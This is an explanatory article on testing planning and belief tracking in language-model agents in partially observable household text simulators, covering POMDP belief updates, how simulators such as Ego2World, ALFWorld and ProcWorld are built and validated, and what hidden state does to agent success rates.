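# Testing planning and belief tracking in language-model agents with a hidden world state and textual feedback

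## The test, the hidden state and the idea of a belief

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model picks one action after another in pursuit of a goal. One way to test them is to give them chores in a simulated house that they can see only in part. The simulator keeps a full record of objects, places and conditions, such as which mug is in the dishwasher and whether the door is shut. This record, called the hidden world state, determines what happens, but the agent never sees it. The agent gets a short text about its immediate surroundings and, when an action fails, a short message called failure feedback. Researchers use such simulators to find out whether an agent keeps an accurate picture of the house and corrects it after an error.

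### One episode, two records

For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might be told to put the mug on the table. It walks to the counter, and the simulator returns a local view showing a kettle and a plate. It then finds that the sink is empty. At the dishwasher, it tries to take out the mug, but the simulator returns a message that the dishwasher is closed. The agent changes its plan to open the door first, take the mug if it is there, and carry it to the table. The mug is there, and the task succeeds.

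The simulator and the agent kept separate records of the kitchen. The simulator's record had the mug in a closed dishwasher from the first step, and this did not change until the agent opened the door. The agent's record changed at almost every step, as it learned that the mug was not on the counter or in the sink and that the dishwasher door was shut. It learned about the door from a refused command, which left the simulator's record unchanged. This simulator checks the door before anything else, so the refusal gave no information about where the mug was. An agent that took the refusal as a sign that the mug was somewhere else would have introduced an error into its own record, and would probably have searched the cupboard next.

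*Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a test compiled from annotated cooking videos. Its simulator stores the kitchen as a graph, with objects and areas as nodes and relations such as "inside" as links. The simulator checks each proposed action's preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to work, against that graph. If they all hold, it applies the action's effects and reports success. Otherwise it leaves the graph unchanged and returns the first precondition that failed. The agent plans from its own graph, built only from what it has observed and from the feedback. This graph is a belief store, an explicit record outside the language model. A sample entry lists a cup in the coffee area, full of coffee, with confidence 0.95 and last observed at step 7. If an entry that the plan depends on gets too old, the agent goes back and looks again.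 Whether the task succeeded is determined from the simulator's graph.

Because the records are separate, an experimenter can erase the agent's record without changing the kitchen. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues ran the model Qwen-Plus through the same tasks twice, once with a lasting belief store and once with a store that they cleared after each small group of actions. One task was to add squash, a drink concentrate, to a glass. With the lasting store, the agent poured the squash. With the cleared store, the agent tried to pick up the squash, but the simulator rejected the attempts and the agent never poured it. This example illustrates how a lasting store could help, but it is weak evidence that it does, because the lasting store produced no detectable gain in completed tasks across all 51 tasks.

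*EgoVine* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The executing program holds the full state, and the acting model gets text about the goal, the visible facts and the history it is allowed to see. During training, the environment can also restore a saved kitchen along with what the model had seen up to that point, so different next actions can start from the same conditions.

### The model underneath

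The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the formulation that work on text environments still uses. It has six parts, here with their kitchen meanings:

- S, the states: every complete arrangement of the kitchen, of which exactly one is true at any moment.
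- A, the actions: go to the sink, open the dishwasher, take the mug.
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- Ω, the observations: all the texts that the simulator can return, failure feedback included.
- O(s′, a, o), the observation function: the probability of receiving text o when action a has led to state s′.
- R, the reward, which expresses the goal: for instance 1 on reaching a state with the mug on the table, and 0 otherwise.

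"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent's observations do not reveal the whole state. For example, an agent that sees a kettle and a plate could be in any of many different kitchens.

Household simulators often make T very simple. In EgoVine, for example, an action has one fixed result in any given state, so the agent's uncertainty comes from what it has not yet seen. Kaelbling and colleagues considered robots whose actions can go wrong. In their small example, a robot moves along a corridor of four squares, and each move has a 10% chance of going the wrong way, so the robot can lose track of its position simply by moving.

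### Updating a belief

A belief, in the ideal case, gives a probability to each possible state in the light of everything observed so far. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in the square brackets uses the old belief to find the probability that the action leads to s′, adding up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving there. The factor O multiplies this by how likely the text o would be if s′ were the true state. Dividing by the overall probability of getting that text makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

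In the mug example, the agent starts out believing that the mug is on the counter (probability 0.40), in the sink (0.25), in the dishwasher (0.20), in the cupboard (0.10) or in the fridge (0.05). It looks at the counter and finds no mug. Looking does not move the mug, so the bracketed sum leaves these probabilities unchanged. The text "no mug here" has probability 0 if the mug is on the counter and 1 if it is anywhere else. Multiplying gives 0, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60. Dividing each by 0.60 gives the middle column below. The last column shows the result of repeating the procedure after the agent looks at the empty sink.

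| Place | At the start | Counter empty | Sink empty too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0 |
| Dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
| Cupboard | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| Fridge | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.143 |

The agent needed only the middle column and the news about the sink to compute the last column. It did not have to remember visiting the counter, and it would have reached the same numbers if it had searched the sink before the counter. This is why a belief can replace the whole history. Kaelbling and colleagues call a properly computed belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that more detail about past actions and observations would add nothing about the current state and would not help the agent earn more reward.

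The belief is properly computed only if the agent has a sensible starting belief and correct versions of T and O. Suppose the kettle hides a mug on the counter from the local view one time in ten. When the agent sees no mug there, the counter keeps a weight of 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04, the total becomes 0.64, and the counter's probability ends at 0.04 / 0.64, or about 0.06, instead of zero. An agent that wrongly assumed a perfect view would never go back to the counter.

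Kaelbling and colleagues argue that remembering only the most likely place is not enough in general, because an agent must also take account of how unsure it is. An agent that has noted only "mug in sink" does not know where to look next if the sink is empty. Keeping the probabilities also shortens the search. If the starting belief is right, searching the five places in order of likelihood takes 2.15 looks on average, against 3 in random order. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, found the same effect in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, after making some hiding places much more likely than others. Agents that could ask for the probabilities finished tasks in fewer actions than agents that could ask only for the list of possible places, although both groups had similar success.

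The full calculation soon becomes unmanageable. One mug that can be in any of five places gives five possible states, but ten such objects give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, not counting whether doors are open. Kaelbling and colleagues identified the need to list every state as a weakness of their methods. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by keeping probabilities only for the object that the task requires and storing everything else as plain facts. They update the target object's probabilities as in the table, setting the searched place to zero and rescaling the rest.

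### A language model with a growing log

Most language-model agents keep no such numbers. *PABU* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the prompt contains the full history of actions and observations and grows with every step. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) states formally that the latest observation alone is not enough, and that the best possible agent must use either the whole history or the belief that follows from it. In the kitchen, the history includes the empty counter and the empty sink, so a careful reader can work out that the dishwasher is now the most likely place, with a probability of 0.571.

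The model has to work this out again from a longer text each time it acts, and nothing in the design makes its answers consistent. An agent that acts on beliefs must behave the same way whether it searched the counter or the sink first, because both histories produce the same belief. A language model reads a different log in each case and may well act differently. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) starts from the observation that a policy can respond to histories without responding to beliefs.

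A modest remedy is to have the model write down its current situation. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) had the agent restate its goal, location, inventory and places visited before each action in ALFWorld. With GPT-3.5, now an old model, this raised the success rate to 77%, from 64% with ReAct, a common prompting method that alternates reasoning with action. Part of the gain may come from restating the goal rather than the state, and success still fell as episodes grew longer.

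An agent's belief covers what it has not seen as well as what it remembers seeing. Kumar and colleagues tried to measure the difference between memory and belief by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B either a queryable memory of past observations or the same memory plus probabilities for the unseen target. The probabilities consistently helped, but some of the advantage came from the starting belief, which used the game's own rules about where each kind of object may appear. The memory-only agents did not have those rules. In one task, an egg lay in the garbage can, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up its 30 actions searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs. It found the egg when it could consult the belief. Sonnet 4.6 also solved most ALFWorld tasks without help, so a strong model may do much of this tracking within its ordinary reasoning, at least in small kitchens.

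It might even do so without representing probabilities over kitchens. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) only requires an internal state to preserve the differences between histories that affect what the agent could observe later. By that standard, a model can discard the colour of the plate if no future text depends on it.

### Where the test comes from

The theory predates language models by decades. Kaelbling and colleagues brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and opened with the example of a robot lost in an office building. They split the robot's controller into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action. A system with a belief store and a language model that plans from it is divided in the same way.

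The text-based kitchens come from computer games. In Zork, a text adventure from around 1980, the player types commands such as "open mailbox" and reads what happens. Jansen (2021), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, describes how such worlds are usually built. A tree records which object is inside which, and rules change the tree when the player acts. Text worlds are easier to build than 3D ones and allow many more kinds of action. They also require no vision, so an agent that goes to the wrong cupboard cannot have misread an image.

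*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) is a Python library that generates text games for research. It stores the state of a game as a set of logical facts, for example that the apple is in the fridge and the fridge is open. The player can take the apple if the player and the fridge are in the same room and the fridge is open. The fact that the apple is in the fridge is then replaced by the fact that the player has it. Côté and colleagues describe such games as POMDPs, in which even the commands for looking around and checking one's possessions reveal nothing beyond the current room. The experimenter sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the task, and can remove the partial observability by adding hidden facts to the text. Every generated game has a solution, which the generator can guarantee by working backwards from the end. For example, it puts the apple in the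 player's hands, creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and shuts the door, and the game starts from that state.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses TextWorld to create text versions of household chores from ALFRED, an earlier set of tasks in a 3D simulator. Each scene has a 3D version and a text version with matching objects. There are six kinds of task: placing an object, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before putting it away. The opening text lists the furniture and appliances but not what they contain. An agent that goes to a closed microwave reads that it is closed, while the simulator may already have a mug recorded inside. When a command fails, the agent is told only that nothing happens.

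Shridhar and colleagues designed the text version to train an agent quickly before moving it to the 3D house, not to test beliefs. Training in text was about seven times as fast as training in the 3D house. The text version ignores some physical limits, such as whether a large pot fits in a microwave. Their agent, BUTLER, was a small network that learned by imitating an expert program and kept a running memory along with its last few observations. For evaluation, they set aside 134 tasks in rooms that BUTLER had never seen. Rozanov and Rei ran general-purpose language models on the same 134 tasks, in text alone.

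## Building the hidden world and its rules

A hidden world consists of a description of its current state and a set of rules for changing that state. The designer has to get both right before a score is a reliable measure of an agent's performance. If a faulty rule stops the agent from opening a drawer, the log shows a refused action, just as it would if the agent had made a mistake.

### Objects, relations and attributes

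Each node in Ego2World's graph has one of four types: an area of the kitchen, an individual object, a substance such as milk, or an intermediate product such as brewed coffee. The links record relations such as one thing being inside another or resting on it. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues gave each object five attributes: a label, an identifier, a location, a condition and an amount, which for a substance is full, partial or empty. Two cups share the label "cup" but have different identifiers, so a goal can require coffee in one particular cup.

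The attributes also limit what the test can cover, because no task can depend on a fact that the graph leaves out. The simulator has no continuous physics, so a cup is either under the dispenser or not. In the October version, the tasks that Cheng and colleagues judged by the final state of the kitchen had 140 conditions in total, of which 61 concerned cleanliness, 49 location and 14 contents.

### Rules for making coffee

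A rule pairs preconditions with effects. The preconditions are simple statements about the graph, such as "the cup is in the coffee area". The simulator applies the effects only if every precondition holds. Effects can add or remove nodes or links, or update attributes.

The May version includes these rules for a capsule coffee machine:

| Action | What must hold | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert capsule | Machine open; machine not loaded; capsule in hand | Machine loaded; hand empty |
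| Brew | Machine loaded; cup under the machine; hand empty | Brewed coffee appears in the cup |
| Consume capsule | Capsule used; capsule in hand | The capsule's node disappears |

In one recorded run, the agent opened the machine and tried to insert a capsule that was still in a storage cabinet, and the simulator rejected the action. The agent fetched the capsule and tried again. The machine was now open and unloaded and the capsule was in the agent's hand, so the simulator marked the machine as loaded and the hand as empty. Inserting another capsule would then have broken two preconditions, because the machine was full and the hand was empty. The agent then put the cup under the dispenser, switched on the machine and waited 30 seconds, after which the cup contained coffee.

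A simulator also needs rules for changes that follow an action without being part of it, such as the coffee appearing while the agent was waiting. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, distinguished action-driven from environment-driven changes. When an agent turns on a tap above a cup, the tap turning on is action-driven and the cup filling is environment-driven.

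Plans often combine several primitive actions, the smallest steps that the simulator checks. In the October version, if the simulator rejects one of them, the effects of the accepted actions before it remain. For example, if an agent opens a bottle, pours from it and then fails to close it, the drink stays in the glass.

The printed brew rule does not require the machine to be closed, and in the recorded run the agent never closed it. Most real capsule machines would not brew while open. A test with this rule cannot detect an agent that forgets to close the machine. The rule also leaves the machine loaded after brewing, so one capsule could fill any number of cups unless another rule prevents it. Cheng and colleagues present the printed rules as samples from a much larger set, which may well include such a rule.

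### Writing a world by hand or from templates

The oldest way to get such rules is to write them by hand. According to Wang and colleagues, building a simulation can take a team of experts weeks or months. The 31 hand-written text games in their study were small, averaging 7.4 action verbs and about ten objects present at a time. The advantage of writing rules by hand is that the writer chose each one and can explain its purpose.

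Templates let designers reuse that work across many worlds. TextWorld's generator, for example, fills the same kinds of rooms and containers with different objects. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with grids of numbered cells, which are much simpler than kitchens. Its program draws a starting grid, executes candidate events and keeps a sequence only if it passes certain tests, such as that the grid doesn't end up empty and that enough of the events change something. Xu, Song and colleagues fixed these settings before evaluating any model. A kitchen generator could use the same method to reject worlds in which the mug is already on the table.

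A mistake in a template appears in every world generated from it. Objects are also placed according to probabilities the designer chose, so an agent that learns those probabilities can find things quickly without having learned much about real kitchens.

### Compiling a kitchen from video

Ego2World takes its layouts and activities from HD-EPIC, 41 hours of unscripted cooking filmed from the cook's viewpoint in nine kitchens. Annotators had already described the footage in short timed narrations, each with a verb and a noun. Cheng and colleagues turned these into a simulator in several stages.

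1. A program lists the narrations with their times, verbs, nouns and any storage places involved.
2. A language model groups neighbouring narrations around one central operation, working through the video in overlapping stretches and filling in a fixed format. Each group keeps the numbers of the narrations it came from.
3. A hand-made table maps more than 300 classes of verb to 155 action types that the simulator can execute.
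4. A validator looks for narrations that no group covers and for malformed groups. It repairs the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model, whose revisions must keep the original evidence and order.
5. The simulator replays each group and stores the graph before and after it.

The May release had 101 videos, 9,130 groups, 426 tasks and 8,306 transition rules.

In one task from the October version, the narration at about nine seconds into the video reads "Pour a small 1/20th measure of squash into the glass", but its noun label is "spoon". The compiled action is to pour squash into the glass, which follows the narration rather than the label. The task's condition is only that the glass contains squash, so an agent that filled the glass to the brim would also pass.

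The footage supplies realistic clutter and tasks that somebody actually carried out, but the simulator's preconditions have to come from somewhere else. A video of someone making coffee shows a capsule going into an open machine, but not what happens when someone tries a closed one, because people rarely do that on camera. The word "compiled" therefore suggests that more of the simulator comes from the footage than does. In May, Cheng and colleagues described their simulator as free of hand-crafted dynamics. In October they wrote that people had curated the preconditions and effects, which seems more accurate.

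The rules also cover only what the curators foresaw. The simulator rejects a physically sensible action if no rule matches it, so an agent can lose points for a good idea.

### Asking a language model to write the world

Using a language model could avoid most of this work. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave a model the narration-like evidence for 50 groups, asked it to write the objects, states and transitions directly, and compared the results with the compiled versions.

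| Method | Evidence covered | Hallucination rate | Key states missing | Replayed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 48% | 80% | 6% |
| Model with self-check | 54% | 42% | 78% | 12% |
| Compiler | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Hallucinations here are objects, states or actions that the evidence did not support. The model often left out an intermediate state such as "open" or "loaded". A single omission is enough to stop a replay, because the next action's precondition fails. Self-checking mostly fixed surface inconsistencies.

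The audit covers only 50 cases, so six per cent is three, and self-checking added three more. The compiler's perfect results also mean little, because the others were judged against its output. The October version does not repeat the audit. The compiler relies on a language model for grouping, so the audit compares a tightly constrained model with one that has almost no constraints.

Later work gave the model tools for finding its own errors. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) had models write rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for preconditions and effects. The model could run a syntax checker and a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. It revised its files up to 50 times in response to their reports. A separate model checked the resulting plan for steps that made no sense. The system produced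 working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 45.3% for the best adaptation of an earlier rule-writing method and 74.5% for the best model that planned directly, without writing rules.

Laule and colleagues counted a plan as working only if it ran in a separate simulator that the model never had access to. This check matters because a file can have perfect syntax and a solvable goal and still describe the wrong world. In one of their domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and models often produced plans that pulled a ring out from underneath another. A planner will allow this move if the rules lack the precondition that the ring must be on top.

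A working plan shows only that the rules are good enough for that plan. A missing precondition may go unnoticed because no step in the plan would have violated it. That is tolerable if the aim is to get a plan, but it is a serious gap in a test of error recovery, where the agent is supposed to run into preconditions it did not expect. *Text2World* (2025) addresses this more directly by first checking that the PDDL is valid and then scoring its preconditions and effects separately against a correct version, which someone has to write.

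Models also write whole simulators as ordinary programs. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 such environments, mostly imitations of everyday software, averaging nearly 2,000 lines of code. Generation succeeded on the first attempt more than 85% of the time, and the failures needed little repair. But a program that runs may still contain impossible tasks. In the unverified web environments examined in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks had a solution executable within the step limit.

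### Asking a language model to act as the world

The other option is to use a language model as the simulator instead of a program. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 the full state of a text game, an action and usually the rules, and asking for the next state. When something should have changed, GPT-4 got the complete result right at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting changes caused by the action (up to 77.1%) than changes caused by the environment (up to 49.7%). Four of the researchers tried the same task on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

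GPT-4 started each of these predictions from a correct state, but a simulator has to build on its own previous answer. Wang and colleagues pointed out that at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct state after ten steps is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Newer models do better. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models could predict the exact next message in several text environments. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77% on ALFWorld and GPT-5 reached 67%. Two small open models trained on 40,000 recorded ALFWorld episodes exceeded 99%, and the better one, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 99.87%. If its errors were independent, about 4% of 30-step episodes would contain at least one wrong message. That may be good enough for training agents cheaply, but the recordings came from the real ALFWorld program, so a test designer would already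 have the simulator that the model was imitating.

Li and colleagues also took the actions agents had chosen in the imitation worlds and replayed them in the real ones. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every episode of TextWorld inside the Qwen imitation, but only 69% of the episodes succeeded when the same actions were replayed in the real program. Some plans that worked in the imitation failed under the real rules, so a test built on the imitation would have overestimated the agent's success rate.

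Long sequences remain difficult even when the model has the exact rules. Xu and colleagues gave models a starting grid and a list of events, and asked for the final grid in one response without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. If each event carried an independent 5% chance of error, accuracy after 64 events would be lower, at under 4% (0.95⁶⁴). After 16 events, most of the model's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells out of about 250. A kitchen simulator's task would be easier in one respect, because it could write down the state after every action.

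*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) came closer to that situation. Models read the code of a small software service, such as a shopping cart, along with a change to its code or stored data. They then predicted the service's responses to 40 further calls. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly predicted 54–62% of the affected responses when they could see the correct earlier responses. They correctly predicted 23–33% when they had no earlier responses or only their own predictions of them. When working from their own predictions, they got all 40 responses right in at most 1.2% of scenarios.

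Zhang counted only the answers that the change affected, because the others are too easy. A predictor that ignored the change would have been right on 75.7% of all calls. Likewise, if the graph of a kitchen holds 50 facts and an action changes two of them, a simulator that never changes anything is 96% accurate.

Stronger models will probably raise all of these figures, but they will also get better at writing simulators, which seems the better use for them here. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a text simulation can drift away from any possible environment over a long run, whereas the outcomes of an executable one can be checked. A program also applies the same rules to every agent, while a model that simulates the kitchen can give two agents different results for the same action in the same state.

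### Checking the world, in order

The checks are much the same however the designer obtains the world. It makes sense to start with the ones that take little effort and catch major faults.

A reference run is a scripted attempt at the task with full access to the hidden state. If it fails, the goal may be impossible, a rule may be missing or a name may point to the wrong object. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) keeps a generated environment only if the environment's own solution earns full reward. In the October version of *Ego2World*, Cheng and colleagues ran the source operations through each episode in order, without resetting the kitchen between tasks. The resulting records satisfied the conditions of all 105 tasks. In eight cases the stored record also included actions from across a task boundary, and they do not treat the run as an independently scored upper bound for agents.

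If a task has no reference solution, a designer can test whether it is solvable by running many agents on it. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) reports running 24 combinations of model and harness on each generated task, and at least one succeeded on every task. This is weaker evidence than a reference solution, because an agent may have succeeded through a loophole.

**Checking that each task fails in its starting state** rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. All 105 Ego2World tasks failed in their starting states. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar routine in Endless Terminals, which tests both the initial and final states before keeping a task.

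The scorer should be tested on wrong and partial results. If the goal is to have a particular cup in a closed cupboard, the scorer should reject the right cup in an open cupboard, a different cup in a closed one, and a state in which the cup's location is missing from the record. Cheng and colleagues ran 317 sets of such cases, one for each condition in the 105 tasks, and the scorer rejected every case it should have. For conditions that require a particular action, the cases included attempts that the simulator had refused.

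A designer should check that independent actions work in either order. Opening the coffee machine and fetching the cup are independent, so if only one order succeeds, the test rewards copying the recorded cook. In a sample of 12 tasks, Cheng and colleagues found ten with two independent changes they could swap, and both orders worked in all ten. The sample is small, and one swap per task falls far short of testing every reasonable plan. A designer should also try orders that ought to fail, such as inserting the capsule before opening the machine.

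**People need to read the rules and goals.** The brew rule could omit the requirement that the machine be closed and still pass every check so far, since the reference run would succeed, the starting state would fail, and a wrong cup would still count as wrong. Testing each written precondition by breaking it would not reveal the missing one. Someone has to ask what else would need to be true in a real kitchen. People also have to compare the goals with the instructions. In seven of the 105 tasks, the evidence from the reference run did not cover every part of the instruction.

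Human review is the least documented part of Ego2World. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that people had validated 1,247 of the 8,306 rules, or 15%, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score does not measure how many rules the reviewers found to be wrong. The October version describes a manual inspection of 5% of the annotations but gives no error rate.

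### When the rules refuse the reference run

A reference run can reveal a problem even when it reaches its goal. In the May version, Cheng and colleagues replayed the original cooks' compiled actions on 47 tasks. The replay reached every goal, but the simulator accepted only 58.9% of its primitive actions. On the same tasks, the simulator accepted 68.4% of the actions of an agent working from its own incomplete belief, so the agent did better than the reference by this measure.

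Cheng and colleagues explain that the simulator applies strict preconditions to every primitive action and a sequence can reach its end point even if some of its steps count as invalid. That is true, but it doesn't explain why two in five steps were invalid. Some rules may have been too strict. The narrations may also have skipped steps that the simulator requires, since few people mention opening a cupboard before taking out a plate. Or the compiler may have attached some actions to the wrong objects.

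The perfect success rate is less reassuring than it looks because, for the May version, Cheng and colleagues derived the goal states by executing the reference actions in a clean copy of the world. If the simulator rejected the action of pouring the milk during that run, the goal would contain no poured milk, and a replay that also failed to pour it would match perfectly. They acknowledge that this scoring method depends partly on the reference.

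The October version loosens this link in two ways. The reference run can add preparatory actions, such as opening a container or freeing a hand, and the conditions come from a separate process in which models draft them and review each other's drafts. The starting-state check would also catch a goal that had lost all its content through refusals, but not one that had lost only the milk, which is another reason to have someone read the goals.

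A designer who finds a figure like 58.9% should sort the refused actions by the precondition that failed. Suppose a run has 100 actions and 41 refusals, 30 of them because a hand was not empty. The likely cause is a single missing step, putting something down, and adding it could raise the share of accepted actions to 89%. If the refusals are spread over dozens of preconditions, the compiler probably matched the narrations to objects badly, and someone will have to go back to the video.

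## Limiting what the agent sees and choosing tasks that depend on the rest

A simulator with correct rules tests very little if the agent can see everything it needs. The designer must decide how much of the hidden state each observation reveals, then choose tasks that the agent cannot finish from the visible part alone. For example, hiding the contents of the fridge makes no difference if the task is to wipe the table.

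### What one look reveals

Many household tests limit what the agent sees to the room it is in. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, built a simplified ALFWorld with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture and 15 movable objects. An agent entering a room reads the names of the furniture there and of the adjoining rooms. It has to walk up to a wardrobe and open it to see what is inside. The opening text lists every room, piece of furniture and object in the house, but not where the furniture and objects are. This list still helps, because an agent looking for slippers learns that the house has a closet.

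*ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter limit based on distance. Its agents saw only what was within 3 metres, or 1.5 metres in the harder setting, along with a few nearby points from which they could look further. At 1.5 metres, even an object in the same room can be out of sight, such as a dresser on the far side of a bedroom. Closed containers hide their contents at any distance, so the agent has to open them to see inside.

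Hints about available actions can undo some of the limits on what the agent sees. Ego2World (Cheng et al.) adds up to 50 hints about actions within reach to each local view. The agent then doesn't have to guess the simulator's vocabulary, so fewer failures come from wording. But if "take mug" appears in the list before the agent has opened the dishwasher that holds the mug, the agent no longer has to search for it. Listing only actions that would succeed also removes the failures needed to test recovery. It is safer to build the list from what the agent has already seen and to include actions that may fail.

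Instructions can also reveal part of the plan. The planning model in Ego2World works on one small group of actions at a time, with an instruction such as "Open the bottle, pour squash into the glass, and close the bottle." The instruction already gives the order of the steps, so the model mostly needs to know where the bottle and glass are.

The choice between text and images affects how to interpret a failure. Wang and colleagues ran ProcWorld both as text and in 3D, using Reflexion, a prompting method that lets an agent retry a failed task up to five times with notes on what went wrong. Qwen2.5-72B completed 27% of tasks in text and 20% in 3D. In the 3D version, a program with perfect knowledge of the images described them to the model in words, but the agent also had to deal with collisions and objects that did not fit where it wanted to put them. Misreading the images was therefore probably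 not the cause of the drop. A vision model of the same size, working directly from the images, completed 22%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training on images improves spatial reasoning, but a two-point difference between differently trained models is weak support. The text version ran 7.8 times as fast and produced a similar ranking of the models, so text is the better default for testing belief tracking.

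Designers can also let the agent use up a resource to get more information. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, did this in a grid game where the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees a five-by-five window of cells. One action widens the window for a single step and another reveals nearby hidden cells, and both use energy. GPT-5 mini used these actions heavily at the start of each game. On the smallest grid, it needed 23 steps on average to win, compared with 35 for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5 mini won 34% of its games and GPT-5.2 won 48%, so GPT-5 mini's wins may have come from easier games.

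Ego2World limits the agent to two visual queries per group of actions. In the Qwen-Plus experiment, the agent made 95 queries with the lasting belief store and 976 with the cleared one, over the same 3,878 groups. The agent used about 15% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, with the lasting store. The number of queries was a much more sensitive measure of whether the agent was using what it remembered than the number of completed tasks.

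### An old video frame and a list of changes

Ego2World takes its images from recorded cooking, which creates an awkward problem. If the agent moves a cup that was on the counter in the video, no frame exists of the counter without it. Cheng and colleagues therefore answer a query about an area with two things:

observation = (recorded frame of the area, text listing the differences between the area at the start of the episode and now)

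Suppose the frame shows a kettle and a cup on the counter, but the agent has since put the cup in the dishwasher. A new query returns the same frame with a note that the cup is no longer on the counter. The text takes precedence when it conflicts with the frame, so the agent's software deletes the entry that places the cup on the counter. The note does not include the cup's new location. The agent should already have that location in its store from when it moved the cup, but if the store has been cleared, it has to search for the cup.

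The text can leave a misleading frame uncorrected because the two refer to different moments. The text reports changes since the start of the episode, while the frame can come from later in the recording. For example, a frame from five minutes in might show a plate that the cook had just brought to the counter. The simulated counter had no plate at the start and has none now, so the text reports no change and nothing corrects the image.

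The text also covers only some kinds of change. It compares the location of objects, whether storage places are open or locked, and whether appliances are on or busy. It does not compare cleanliness or contents, which make up more than half of the final-state conditions. An agent that has washed a pan and looks at it again may get a picture of a dirty pan with no correction. The belief store does not help much here, because the part given to the planning model lists each object's location but not its cleanliness. That part also stops at 30 objects in alphabetical order, so in a crowded kitchen it leaves out objects late in the alphabet, such as the whisk.

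These problems come from using old footage. A simulator that writes its observations directly from the current hidden state would avoid them, but would lose the real kitchen's appearance.

### How much difference hiding makes

In ProcWorld, the largest published comparison, Wang and colleagues ran 12 open language models with five prompting methods on 3,600 chores in 50 houses. A typical chore was putting a tomato in the fridge, and some required slicing and heating something first. An agent failed if it had not finished within 50 steps. They report that success fell by 76.43% when reach was limited to 1.5 metres, compared with the "full" setting, where reach was unlimited.

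That fall is relative. Success dropped from 81.19% to 19.12%, or 62 percentage points, and was 38.03% at 3 metres. These figures match the results of a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the five prompting methods, although Wang and colleagues attribute them to the "state-of-the-art" models. With Reflexion, the model's best method, success dropped from 88.7% to 29.3%.

The fall can't be attributed entirely to not knowing where things are, because the 1.5-metre limit also changed how the agent moved. In the full setting, it could jump straight to any object, as in ALFWorld, but with the limit it had to walk there in short stages. Across all the models, the share of actions spent on moving around rose from 54% to 76%. Out of 50 steps, that leaves about 12 for handling objects instead of 23, and a chore that involves slicing, heating and two containers may need most of those 12. Many of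 the failures may have come from running out of steps.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents a map that let them return directly to any place they had visited. Average success across the 12 models at 1.5 metres rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%, so retracing old routes was not the main difficulty, though reaching new places may have been. A cleaner experiment would keep the walking the same and change only what the agents know, for example by giving one group a complete list of where everything is.

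The language models all date from 2024, and today's strongest models would probably do much better. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o only with the map and one prompting method. It completed 18.9% of tasks at 1.5 metres, compared with 16.9% for Qwen2.5-72B in the same conditions.

Newer models still had trouble in the grid game. The agent sees at most 25 cells at a time, out of 36 on the smallest grid and 100 on the largest. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48% on the smallest grid to 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro's was 50% on the smallest, 28% on the middle grid and 38% on the largest. Each figure comes from 50 games, so a ten-point difference could be chance. Larger grids also mean longer journeys, which is the same difficulty as in ProcWorld.

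### Tasks that defeat a script

Suppose the task is to put the mug on the table, and the mug always starts in the closed dishwasher. A script of five commands (go to the dishwasher, open it, take the mug, go to the table, put it down) succeeds every time without using any observations.

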